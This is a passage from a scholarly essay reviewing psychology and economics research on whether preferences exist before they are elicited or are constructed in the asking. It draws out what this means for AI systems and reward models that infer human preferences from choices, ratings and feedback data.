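Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, tested this by controlling the order. When participants listed their reasons in the order that people use spontaneously, the usual difference in patience appeared. When they listed them in the reverse order, it disappeared. Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, combined 27 papers on the theory. Across these studies, setting the order of the reasons reduced the effect of framing on choice from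 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations. The order of retrieval therefore seems to matter a good deal, though it leaves a sizeable effect unexplained. (Johnson and Weber are also two of the four people who carried out the meta-analysis.)

In both of these accounts, influence runs only from considerations to a choice. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) found that an emerging choice also changes how people value the considerations. In the study, 28 students imagined waiting for job offers and rated features such as a cubicle or a long commute on a scale from −5 to +5. They then received two offers. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but little holiday and a salary $600 below the industry average. Bonnie's Best offered a cubicle and a 35-minute commute, but more holiday and a salary $800 above the average. After choosing, the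 students rated the same features again. Those who chose Bonnie's Best minded the cubicle and the commute less and valued the salary and holiday more, while those who chose Splendor changed in the opposite direction.

The average rating in favour of the chosen job rose from 0.41 before the offers to 0.95 just after the choice. A week later it was 0.10, not significantly different from its starting value. In a second experiment, 82 students also chose between another pair of jobs. For that pair, the average rose from 0.84 to 1.56 and fell back to 1.01 after ten minutes. Three of the four groups of choosers returned to their starting level within about 15 minutes. The students who chose Bonnie's Best did not, and Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation why.

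Earlier experiments by the same researchers suggest that most of the change happens before people commit, so they aren't only justifying a choice they have already made. Simon and colleagues think the change helps people choose between nearly tied options by making one look clearly better. The jobs were imaginary, and the questions in the middle round named the employers, which might have affected the ratings. But if the results carry over to real decisions, construction here mainly exaggerates a preference that people already had. A designer who asks for ratings just after a choice will tend to learn which option the person prefers but overestimate how strongly they prefer it.

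### The case for preferences that people discover

Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to eliminate preference reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis (1996). He argued that people have consistent preferences but do not automatically know what they are. Their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive and contain systematic errors. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, they find out what they want and act on it. In experiments like those of Lichtenstein and Slovic, then, people would mostly be answering before they have learned what they want. On this hypothesis, θ exists before the question is asked, but the person has to infer it too.

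The best evidence for Plott's view comes from markets. In Cox and Grether's repeated auctions, bids came into line with choices, and Slovic reports that Chu and Chu (1990) also eliminated reversals with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Trading alone did not eliminate reversals in Knez and Smith's experiment, where people traded bets with one another, or in Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's, which used participants with inconsistent prices as money pumps.

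However, penalties give people a reason to make their prices and choices consistent whether or not they have a preference, and bidders may simply copy one another. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested for copying in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003). The gap between people's buying and selling prices narrowed with repetition, as Plott would expect, but their bids also moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. Someone who is finding out what a bet is worth to them has no obvious reason to follow those prices. In *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies – and Creates New Ones* (2009), Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that repeated auctions removed the usual preference reversals but that a different pattern of inconsistency appeared. So the kind of experience people get seems to affect the preference they end up with, as well as how consistently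 they express it.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher known for demonstrating construction effects, offered a second defence of existing preferences. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, he accepts that context influences answers but thinks his colleagues have claimed too much. People find it hard to judge absolute values and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. A shopper who cannot tell whether a pillow is worth $40 can see that it costs less than the one beside it. Many experiments supply such comparisons and give participants no chance to use the product. Simonson expects the comparisons to matter less, and stable likes and dislikes to matter more, once people have tried the pillow.

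He calls these stable likes and dislikes inherent preferences. People know about some of them, and Research Live's *Why do I like pillows?* lists heavy metal, cucumber sandwiches and facing forwards on a train as examples. Others stay dormant until a person comes across the right product, which may not have been invented yet.

Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, argue that several construction effects could not occur unless people already had some preferences. The decoy effect, for example, depends on people seeing that the decoy is worse than another option, so they must already prefer lower prices or higher quality. This argument is convincing, and it rules out the extreme view that people have no preferences before they are asked. But it shows only that people know which direction they prefer on each feature, not that they know how much of one feature they would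 give up for another.

*Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, objects that theories of construction already allowed for stable preferences and that the meaning of "inherent" is unclear. It also argues that context can change how much people enjoy something, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. If so, sleeping on the pillow is not a neutral test of a hidden preference, because the price or the sales talk may affect how comfortable it feels. Kivetz and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Simonson, admit that the distinction between inherent and constructed preferences is currently difficult to test. Simonson's own attraction to the pillow might have come from a dormant preference or from the shop's influence.

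### Which kinds of experience stabilise a preference

Most researchers accept that people become more consistent in areas they know well. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) tried to find out which part of experience causes this. They used unpleasant noises because they needed something nobody had a preference about yet. Each noise had a loudness, a duration and a number of points the listener would earn towards their pay.

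The 84 participants began with one of four kinds of practice. Some read descriptions of the noises, and some read the descriptions and heard the noises. The rest chose between two noises twenty times and heard the one they chose. For half of this last group the choices were easy, because the two noises were equally loud and long but one was worth fewer points. The other half faced hard choices, in which the noise worth more points was also more unpleasant in some way. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new noises and divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they liked each. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever someone chose one noise over another but later gave it fewer points.

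They conclude that hard choices stabilise preferences fastest. Over the 45 choices, violations fell significantly in the other three groups but not in the hard-choice group, as we would expect if this group had already done most of its learning. The evidence is fairly weak, because the total number of violations did not differ significantly between groups in any planned comparison. The result for confidence was clearer. People who had practised on easy choices expressed much stronger preferences than people who had practised on hard ones, apparently because the easy practice had taught them that choosing between noises was simple in general. A system that treats confident answers as evidence of settled preferences could therefore be badly wrong.

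In another of their experiments, 39 people made twelve choices, each from three microwave ovens, and rated all the ovens at the end. Their choices became faster, and the share that conflicted with their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. But random choices would conflict with the ratings about two thirds of the time, so the early choices were little better than random by this measure. The later choices were also made closer in time to the ratings, so conflicts could have become less common because people's preferences kept changing, not because they settled.

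These experiments measure consistency but do not compare the preferences that people reached by different routes, so they cannot show whether practice reveals a preference or creates one. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish settling a preference from acquiring a taste. Someone who learns exactly how much they will pay for a lighter pushchair is becoming more certain of a trade-off, whereas a beer drinker who starts with sweet, light beers and comes to prefer bitter ones has changed the trade-off.

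### Answers computed from stable ingredients

On a view between these two, people work out their preferences on the spot from more stable things, such as values, memories and tastes. Kivetz and colleagues give the example of a child who tastes chocolate and broccoli for the first time and prefers the chocolate. The child forms this new preference from an existing liking for sweet things. Similarly, a person may have a lasting wish for a faster computer but decide only in the shop which processor would satisfy it.

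Tversky and Simonson (1993) proposed a formula that combines the two parts:

V(x, S) = v(x) + w × g(x, S).

Here v(x) is the value option x has for the person regardless of context, S is the set of options on offer, g(x, S) is the advantage x gets from its place in that set, and w is the weight of context. Suppose someone's v is 6 for fish and 5 for chicken, and their w is 2. They like to order the middle-priced dish, so g is 1 for that dish and 0 for any other. If the menu has only fish at $12 and chicken at $15, they choose the fish. If the restaurant adds a steak at $25 that they don't much like, the chicken becomes the middle-priced dish, its total rises to 7, and they choose the chicken.

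This would save the idea of a hidden variable in a modified form, with the person's underlying valuation, v, as the fixed quantity and the menu as part of the observation model. An assistant that accounts for the menu can explain both orders with one v. One that ignores the menu must treat one order as an error or conclude that the person's tastes have changed, and if it has seen only the longer menu, it cannot tell whether the person likes chicken or mid-priced dishes.

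The repair works only if the ingredients include the quantity the assistant needs. In the lunch example, θ is the rate at which the user trades health against taste. But Simonson thinks that trade-offs are among the hardest things for people to judge, and that their preferences about a product's features are mostly for more or less of each feature. A user might always want food to be healthier and tastier but have no settled rate of exchange between the two. These ingredients would be stable and would rule out a meal that was both less healthy and less tasty than another, but they would not decide between a salad and a burger, which is the decision the assistant wanted θ for.

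The missing number need not mean that such a person is confused. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, argues that people often have no complete and stable ranking of what they want, and that this is reasonable. She agrees that it is a mistake to prefer a treatment that cures 80% of patients to one that fails to cure 20%, but thinks that economists and lawyers wrongly treat all preference construction as a mistake of this kind. She also considers the reply that people have a complete ranking at the moment of choice, and answers that if the ranking lasts only for that moment, the theory becomes almost a tautology. The same is true of a model that gives θ a new value for every question, since it could fit any set of answers but could not predict them.

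When people have not yet worked out a trade-off, a designer could help them do so instead of trying to infer it. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended this for surveys on the value of the environment. In a passage Slovic quotes, they say survey designers should act "not as archaeologists" but "as architects".

### Genuine, constructed and empty feedback

People who judge the outputs of language models often face unfamiliar questions about values, such as whether an answer on a political topic is fair. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these judgments may not reflect genuine preferences, and that developers should check this before deciding how to combine the judgments. They sort answers into four categories. A person with a non-attitude has no preference and answers because the task requires it. The political scientist Philip Converse described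 non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political question, months apart, looked almost random. A constructed preference contains some information but depends on which considerations come to mind. A measurement artefact comes from a misreading or a badly designed task. A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, though it may not be fully formed.

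To illustrate the categories, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people rate replies from language models. They found 44 cases in which one person rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart.

| Category | Example of a reply | One person's ratings out of 100 | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A greeting in answer to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
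| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A repetition of the prompt | 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but not fully formed | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The table covers only inconsistent cases, so it does not imply that 57% of all feedback is empty. Among all 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items in PRISM, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. The categories also depend partly on judgments about content. Ghafouri and colleagues treat unstable ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, so unstable ratings of generic content would be expected to fall into that category, and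 all of them did. Another possible explanation is that these ratings were comparisons, as Simonson would expect. People in PRISM often rate replies from several models side by side, so the same greeting could have been the best of one set and the worst of another.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of the 281 comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. People therefore usually rated both versions similarly, even though the wording differed more than in many framing experiments.

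Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. The difference in ratings could partly be an effect of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent raters would favour strict people over lenient ones, whether or not the strict people's preferences were more genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

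Inattention is a simpler explanation for all of these results, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Their consistency tests, however, cannot detect stable differences in how people interpret a word. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look reliable, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

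They accept that developers can defensibly train on some unstable answers. Choosing A over B in 75% of contexts, for example, is in their view "a quantifiable weak preference". The Boltzmann rule fits this case with β times the difference in reward equal to about 1.10. But the same 75% could come from someone who has no preference and tends to pick whichever answer appears first, if A usually appears first. Randomising the order would bring this person down to 50%, and the estimated difference in reward would correctly be zero.

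No equivalent correction exists for a person whose preference really depends on what comes to mind, because the percentage depends on which contexts the developer samples. Suppose someone chooses the more cautious of two answers when the task makes them think of safety, and the more useful one when it makes them think of getting work done. They will choose caution 75% of the time on a platform where three quarters of the tasks bring safety to mind, but only 25% of the time on one where a quarter do. Reward models trained on the two platforms will therefore rank the answers in opposite orders.

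## Explaining inconsistent answers with a fixed hidden reward

A defender of the fixed hidden reward model can accept that people give inconsistent answers and still hold that one θ lies behind them. A bathroom scale can show different weights on tiles and on carpet even though the person's weight hasn't changed. Inconsistent answers may mean only that the designer has chosen the wrong observation model. The defender can repair that model by adding random noise, by describing how people perceive their options, or by giving each way of asking its own bias. The later repairs explain more of the evidence but make θ harder to infer.

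### Random utility and the decoy effect

A random utility model gives each option a fixed utility, adds a random error, and assumes that the person picks the option with the highest total. For option A, the total is U(A) = u(A) + ε(A). The errors can represent slips, passing moods or differences in taste between people. The Boltzmann rule is a random utility model, as are models that use normally distributed errors or allow the errors of similar options to be correlated.

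The family of random utility models is very broad. In the lecture *Preference reversal or limited sampling*, Natenzon (2016) cites Block and Marschak's 1960 result that every such model is equivalent to assigning a probability to each complete ranking of the options. Three options have six possible rankings, so the model assumes only that one of the six applies on each occasion, with some fixed probability.

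Even so, the family makes a testable prediction. If someone picks A from A, B and C, then A's total was higher than B's and also higher than C's. The same errors would have made A win against B alone. Therefore

P(A from {A, B, C}) = P(U(A) > U(B) and U(A) > U(C)) ≤ P(U(A) > U(B)) = P(A from {A, B}).

Adding an option cannot raise another option's share of choices. This property is called regularity, and proving it requires only the assumption that the errors follow the same distribution whichever options are offered.

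The Boltzmann rule makes a stronger prediction, that the ratio of A's share to B's stays the same when C is added. This can fail even when people choose rationally. Suppose commuters drive half the time and take a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The Boltzmann rule gives each option a third, but the new bus gives people no reason to drive less. A random utility model in which the two buses share their error terms solves this problem and still satisfies regularity.

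The decoy effect is harder to explain. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which one group chose between $6 and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a plainer pen. Only 2% did, but the share taking the nice pen rose to 46%. No set of probabilities over rankings can produce this rise, because anyone who ranks the nice pen above both alternatives would also have taken it over the money. The effect also appears when the same people choose twice. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) summarises a 1982 study in which 93 people chose between pairs of products, such as two cars or two beers, then chose again two weeks later with a decoy added to each pair. The share choosing the option that was clearly better than the decoy rose by nine percentage points.

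Later studies have had mixed results. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, knew of only five studies that had found the effect with realistic options, two of them by Simonson and Tversky, and could replicate none of the five. When they offered pictures of fruit, for instance, adding a mouldy apple did not make people more likely to choose the good one. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, likewise describe the effect as robust when options are given in numbers but rare when people choose between visual ones. By contrast, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, fixed their methods in advance, tested 2,293 people on six kinds of product, and found a robust effect with both numbers and graphs. The size of the effect depended on the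 format and on the order of the options on the screen.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *Attraction to similar options*, participants chose the option favoured by the decoy an average of 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Only about a fifth of participants differed reliably from 50%, and 29% of those chose the favoured option less than half the time.

Many of these studies measure relative shares, which do not directly test regularity. Hasan and colleagues, for example, compare choices of the favoured option with choices of its competitor and leave out people who chose the decoy. Suppose two products each have a 50% share, and after a decoy appears the shares are 48%, 40% and 12%. The first product's share relative to the second has risen from 50% to about 55%, which contradicts the Boltzmann rule. But its share of all choices has fallen, so a random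 utility model could still fit. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that decoys robustly changed relative shares but raised absolute shares only weakly. The evidence is therefore strong against the Boltzmann rule, but weaker against random utility models in general than the number of decoy studies suggests.

### Context as evidence about a stable value

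Two research groups have tried to explain decoy effects while still assuming that people's values are stable. They suggest that people do not know exactly how much each option is worth to them, and that the other options on offer help them estimate it. Natenzon (2019) presents one such model, the Bayesian probit, in *Random Choice and Learning* and tests it on frogs.

Female túngara frogs choose mates by their calls. Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan played the calls of three simulated males through loudspeakers and noted which one the females approached.

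| Calls played | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 37% | 63% | |
| B and C | | 69% | 31% |
| A and C | 84% | | 16% |
| A, B and C | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| A, B and C, with C not available to choose | 61% | 39% | |

A's share rises from 37% to 55% when C joins the other two, which violates regularity. Lea and Ryan concluded that the frogs choose irrationally.

In Natenzon's model, each call has a fixed value μ, but the frog perceives only μ plus an error. She also has a general idea of how good calls tend to be, and picks the call with the highest expected value given everything she has heard. Similar calls have similar errors, which largely cancel when she compares them. The model takes this idea from experiments on perception, in which people find it easier to say which of two triangles is larger if the triangles have similar shapes. For two calls it gives

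P(A over C) = Φ(√(p/2) × (μ(A) − μ(C)) / √(1 − σ(A, C))).

Here p is the precision of her hearing, σ is the correlation between the errors for the two calls, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Natenzon estimates the values of B, A and C as 1.96, 0.45 and −0.57. B is further above C than A is, but the frogs picked A over C more reliably than they picked B over C. In the model, this happens because A and C are more similar. The estimated correlation is 0.95 between A and C and zero between B and C, so the difference between A and C counts for more than four times as much as it would with no correlation.

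To see why hearing C makes the frog less likely to choose B, suppose she can tell only that A is better than C. Before she heard anything, all six rankings of the three calls from best to worst were equally likely. A ranks above C in three of them: B-A-C, A-B-C and A-C-B. A is best in two of these and B in one, so A is now more likely than B to be the best call, even though she has learned nothing about B. When she hears only A and B, she has no such reason to favour A.

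The model makes the observed choices at least 360 times more probable than any random utility model does. That ratio overstates the evidence for the model, since Natenzon estimates seven quantities from only six independent proportions. A more informative test left out the last row of the table. The model correctly predicted that 61% would choose A, while the best random utility model predicted 42%. However, the omitted row closely resembles the one above it, which Natenzon had used to fit the model. On this account, the frogs always value B most, and an observer who knew how they perceive calls could recover that order from choices that seem to contradict it.

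Howes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for people choosing between bets. One problem in an earlier experiment by Douglas Wedell offered an 83% chance of $12 or a 67% chance of $15. Both bets are worth about $10 on average, but that is hard to calculate in one's head. The decoy was a 78% chance of $10. It is easy to see that the 83% bet beats the decoy on both probability and payoff, whereas the 67% bet beats it only on payoff. Howes and colleagues assume that a person combines a rough calculation of each bet's value with such simple comparisons, then picks the bet with the highest expected value given both.

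In their simulations, a chooser who used both sources of information earned more than one who relied on calculation alone, but also showed decoy effects as long as the calculation was imprecise. The model predicted reversals for the three decoy positions where Wedell had found them and none for a fourth position that favoured neither bet. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) found that the effect persisted when one bet was worth somewhat more than the other, so that choosing the worse bet reduced people's expected winnings, but disappeared when the difference was large. This supports the model, because people who use the decoy when they are unsure which bet is better should stop doing so when the answer is obvious.

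Both models assume that nobody selected the available options to influence the choice. A salesperson who adds an overpriced car to make another look attractive breaks that assumption, and the customer then learns nothing from the decoy about which car suits them. The customer's reasoning might work in most situations but fail in the showroom. The results also depend on what people expect. In the simulations by Howes and colleagues, the effect shrinks and finally reverses as the trade-off between chances and prizes becomes nearly perfect.

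*Learning What to Want* raises a different objection. If extra options teach people about a stable value, people should remember what they learned, and a decoy should not keep changing the same person's choices. But experimenters can produce this effect repeatedly. This is evidence against the explanation that people gradually discover their values. It is weaker evidence against Howes and colleagues' model, in which the chooser makes a new, imprecise calculation each time.

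Like Tversky and Simonson's formula, these models would let an AI system learn a fixed θ from choices that depend on the menu. But they drop the assumption, central to the cooperative game, that the human knows θ. They also leave reversals between choices and prices largely unexplained. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* reports that these reversals are no less common when people can compare bets more easily while pricing them.

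### A bias term for each procedure

A designer who wants to keep θ in the face of those reversals can give each procedure its own bias. Suppose a person chooses the P bet, with its high chance of winning, over the $ bet, with its large prize, 60% of the time, but gives the P bet the higher price only 25% of the time. It is convenient to turn these percentages into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because under the Boltzmann rule the log-odds equal β times the difference in reward. Call that quantity δ. A positive δ means that the person wants the P bet more. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41 and those of 25% are −1.10, so without any bias δ would have to equal both numbers. Adding a bias b for each procedure gives

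δ + b(choice) = 0.41

δ + b(price) = −1.10.

The model now fits perfectly for any value of δ, because the two biases can offset any change in δ. The designer has two equations and three unknowns, so the data determine only the difference between the biases, which is 1.51.

| Further assumption | δ | b(choice) | b(price) | Bet the person wants more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices are unbiased | 0.41 | 0 | −1.51 | P bet |
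| Prices are unbiased | −1.10 | 1.51 | 0 | $ bet |
| The biases are equally large | −0.35 | 0.75 | −0.75 | $ bet |
| Prices are expected to be twice as distorted as choices | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.20 | P bet |

The last row comes from a Bayesian calculation that assumes both biases are probably near zero, with a standard deviation twice as large for prices, and that the designer has no prior opinion about δ. With equal standard deviations, the same calculation gives the row above. Which bet an AI system buys for the person would therefore depend on a guess about which procedure distorts answers more. More answers of the same kind would not settle this, and asking for ratings as well would add one equation but also one more unknown bias.

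The model still makes predictions about other people if the biases are the same for everyone. Suppose a second person chooses the P bet 80% of the time. Her log-odds are 1.39, so her δ is 0.98 higher than the first person's, whatever his is. Her log-odds for pricing should then be −0.12, so she should give the P bet the higher price 47% of the time. If she does, the designer has some evidence for a stable quantity behind both procedures. But the designer can tell from it only that she likes the P bet more than he does, not whether either of them likes it more than the $ bet.

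A designer who tries to measure the biases on a pair with a known δ, such as two identical bets, could miss the bias in pricing. Identical bets have a δ of zero, so any preference between them would come entirely from bias. But the bias in pricing seems to come from the size of the prize, which is the same for both bets. The test would find no bias even if pricing strongly distorted comparisons between bets with different prizes.

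Flexible machine-learning models can learn from data how the available options affect one another. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) extends the Boltzmann rule in this way. Such a model can show that an option does better in some sets than in others. Deciding which set shows the option's true value requires a further assumption, as it does with choices and prices.

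### Separating reward from irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the difficulty extends beyond bets. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and limits. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). The paper assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, to separate the problem from any shortage of data.

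"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway. Take someone who always orders the salad. She might want healthy food and choose well, or she might want unhealthy food and always choose the opposite of what she wants. She might also want nothing in particular and order salads by reflex. The Boltzmann rule already allows the second possibility, since reversing the sign of both β and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Designers rule it out by assuming that β is positive. That assumption seems obvious, but they did not learn it from the person's choices.

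The usual response to such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given pair of planner and reward. They find that this does not help. Reversing both the planner and the reward barely lengthens the program, so a person's true reward and its opposite are about equally simple. Some absurd pairs are also among the simplest, such as a perfectly rational person whose only wish is to do whatever she does.

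They also argue that the explanation we would consider sensible is more complicated than these. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an arbitrary number affects what a person will pay, and why the effect differs between wine and chocolate. They support this conjecture with examples but do not prove it, and the whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language. But the designer's problem does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were as simple as the absurd ones, simplicity would give no reason to choose it.

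People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. An AI system would need some too, and their result leaves open how many. Several kinds would make θ identifiable, at least within a chosen family of models:

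- The designer assumes a specific error, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimates its size together with the reward.
- The designer assumes that people are close to rational apart from noise, and lets the system learn moderate departures from that.
- The designer observes people in tasks where the reward is known, learns how they make mistakes there, and assumes that they make the same mistakes elsewhere.

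Natenzon's model recovers the frogs' values because it assumes that the frogs combine evidence correctly. The triangle experiments take the last approach, since everyone knows that the larger triangle is the right answer. But mistakes about triangles may not resemble mistakes about jobs or medical treatments.

If we ask people which of their choices were mistakes, their answers also need an observation model, because those answers can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky (1974) in which people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known problem with bets, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

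### Question order and answers that exist in advance

In every case so far, the defender could keep θ by adding something to the observation model. Some researchers have looked for data that would rule out any answer existing before the question, beginning with the effects of question order. In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among people with an opinion on both, 53% said yes about Clinton when the question about him came first and 59% when it followed the question about Gore. For Gore, 76% said yes when the question about him came first and 67% when it came second.

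Quantum probability models offer one explanation. They use the mathematics of quantum physics but don't require the brain to be a quantum device. In a simple version, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length one drawn on a page, and each question has two perpendicular lines, one for yes and one for no. The probability of an answer is the square of the length of the arrow's shadow on that answer's line, and giving the answer turns the arrow to lie along the line. Suppose a person is certain to say yes to question A, and the lines for question B are at 45 degrees to those for A. If she answers B first, the probability that she then says yes to A drops from 100% to 50%, and she never has definite answers to both questions at the same time.

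Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite such models among the evidence that asking about a preference "is itself an intervention in preference formation". The best support for the models comes from a prediction that Zheng Wang, Jerome Busemeyer and two colleagues tested in 2014. The models predict that the share of people who answer both questions the same way, yes twice or no twice, does not depend on the order of the questions. In the Gallup poll, that share was 78% in both orders. Wang and colleagues found that the prediction generally held across 70 national surveys.

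However, David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder pointed out in 2018 that a model with fixed opinions can make the same prediction using ordinary probability. Suppose everyone has a settled opinion of each man, but about a third of people repeat their first answer when they hear the second question. Matching answers then come from people whose two opinions agree and from repeaters whose opinions differ, and both groups are the same size in either order. With suitable opinions, this model reproduces every figure in the Gallup poll to within about one percentage point. The successful prediction is therefore not evidence that people lacked opinions of Clinton and Gore.

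Another problem with the simple quantum model is that it implies people will often change their answer about Clinton if they are asked about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again. But people who have just answered a question usually give the same answer again. More complicated quantum models can allow for this, but they lose some of the original's appeal.

Contextuality tests, which also come from physics, make fewer assumptions about how people answer. Suppose people must order two courses, one heavy and one light. One group orders a starter and a main course, another a main course and a dessert, and a third a starter and a dessert. Everyone can follow the rule. But nobody who had chosen a heavy or light version of all three courses in advance could be sure of following it, because at least two of the three would be the same kind. If half of each group chose the heavy version of each course,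 we could detect that the answers depended on the pairing only by looking at the pairs together, not from the figures for any single course.

In real data, those single-course figures usually change with the pairing. Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala developed a method that allows for such changes and then tests whether any dependence remains. In 2016, Dzhafarov, Kujala and Ru Zhang applied it to a range of earlier behavioural experiments and found none. Two later studies did find some, one by Víctor Cervantes and Dzhafarov in 2018 and one by Irina Basieva and colleagues in 2019. In both, the instructions linked people's answers by a rule, much as in the meal example.

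Researchers disagree about what this means for psychology. Matt Jones showed in 2019 that contextuality in Dzhafarov and Kujala's sense is equivalent to the presence of hidden influences, which push different people's answers in opposite directions and so partly cancel in the totals. Such influences would be astonishing in physics if the two measurements took place far apart, but they are ordinary in a restaurant. A diner who loves heavy main courses will order a light starter under the rule, and may order a heavy starter if the other course is a dessert. Her tastes are the same in both cases. The test rules out a fixed answer for each course, but not a fixed θ that, together with the rest of the order, determines her answer.

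### The rational agent behind the errors

If no pattern of answers can rule out a hidden θ, the case for it must rest on something other than how well it fits the answers. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen without those mistakes. In their view, this method tacitly assumes that every person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Psychologists have found plenty of evidence for the distortions, but the inner agent comes from economic theory.

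To test the idea, they imagine someone with unlimited attention, information and powers of reasoning, whom they call SuperReasoner, in a cafeteria where the display affects whether people take cake or fruit. Economists often assume that a person who made no errors would choose the same food however it was displayed. But SuperReasoner might feel a stronger desire for cake when it is at the front. He knows how the display affects him and has made no mistake in logic. He cannot work out by reasoning how much he ought to want cake, so his preference can depend on the display even though his reasoning is perfect.

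This argument does not apply equally to all the evidence. Some inconsistencies involve errors that the person would recognise, such as misreading "200 people will be saved" or failing to multiply a chance by a prize. Howes and colleagues can say exactly what their chooser gets wrong, because a bet has an average payoff that does not depend on anyone's feelings. The value of cake does depend on the person's feelings, as does the value of most things people ask an AI assistant to choose for them.

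Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, replied to Infante and colleagues in the same year. He argued that economists can correct preferences for mistakes without believing in an inner agent, because they use the corrected preferences as evidence of what would make people better off. This makes the method easier to defend, but θ then represents a person's welfare, and a designer needs some view of what welfare is to decide which choices are evidence of it.

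The economist Douglas Bernheim defends a version without hidden preferences. He and Antonio Rangel had proposed discarding choices in which people misunderstood their options and keeping the rest, even where they conflict. One option counts as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. If the person understood both questions, this rule would rank neither bet above the other. It avoids the arbitrary biases in the table, but only because it drops the claim that a single δ exists. It would give no guidance to an assistant that has to buy one of the bets.

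Some defenders of a hidden preference point to how people respond when they notice an inconsistency. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then showed them where their choices between lotteries had broken those rules. Many participants revised their choices to fit the rules, which suggests that they saw the inconsistency as a mistake. But SuperReasoner might feel no need to revise. And someone who chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet can become consistent by changing either answer, so her revision would be evidence for a settled θ only if she changed the same answer regardless of which one the experimenter questioned first.

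## How much preferences change over days and years

People also give different answers when asked the same question twice. This is relevant to the assumption that θ is fixed, but a changed answer does not always mean a changed preference. The person may have picked the other option by chance, as the Boltzmann rule allows. They may have been in a passing state, such as hunger or arousal. Kanwal and Tran say such states reliably alter how impatient people are and how they judge risks. Or their preference may have changed for good, as when someone gives up meat.

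The fixed hidden reward model can also allow for hunger if the designer treats hunger as part of the situation and includes in θ how much the user wants a rich meal when hungry. Only lasting changes in preferences contradict the model outright.

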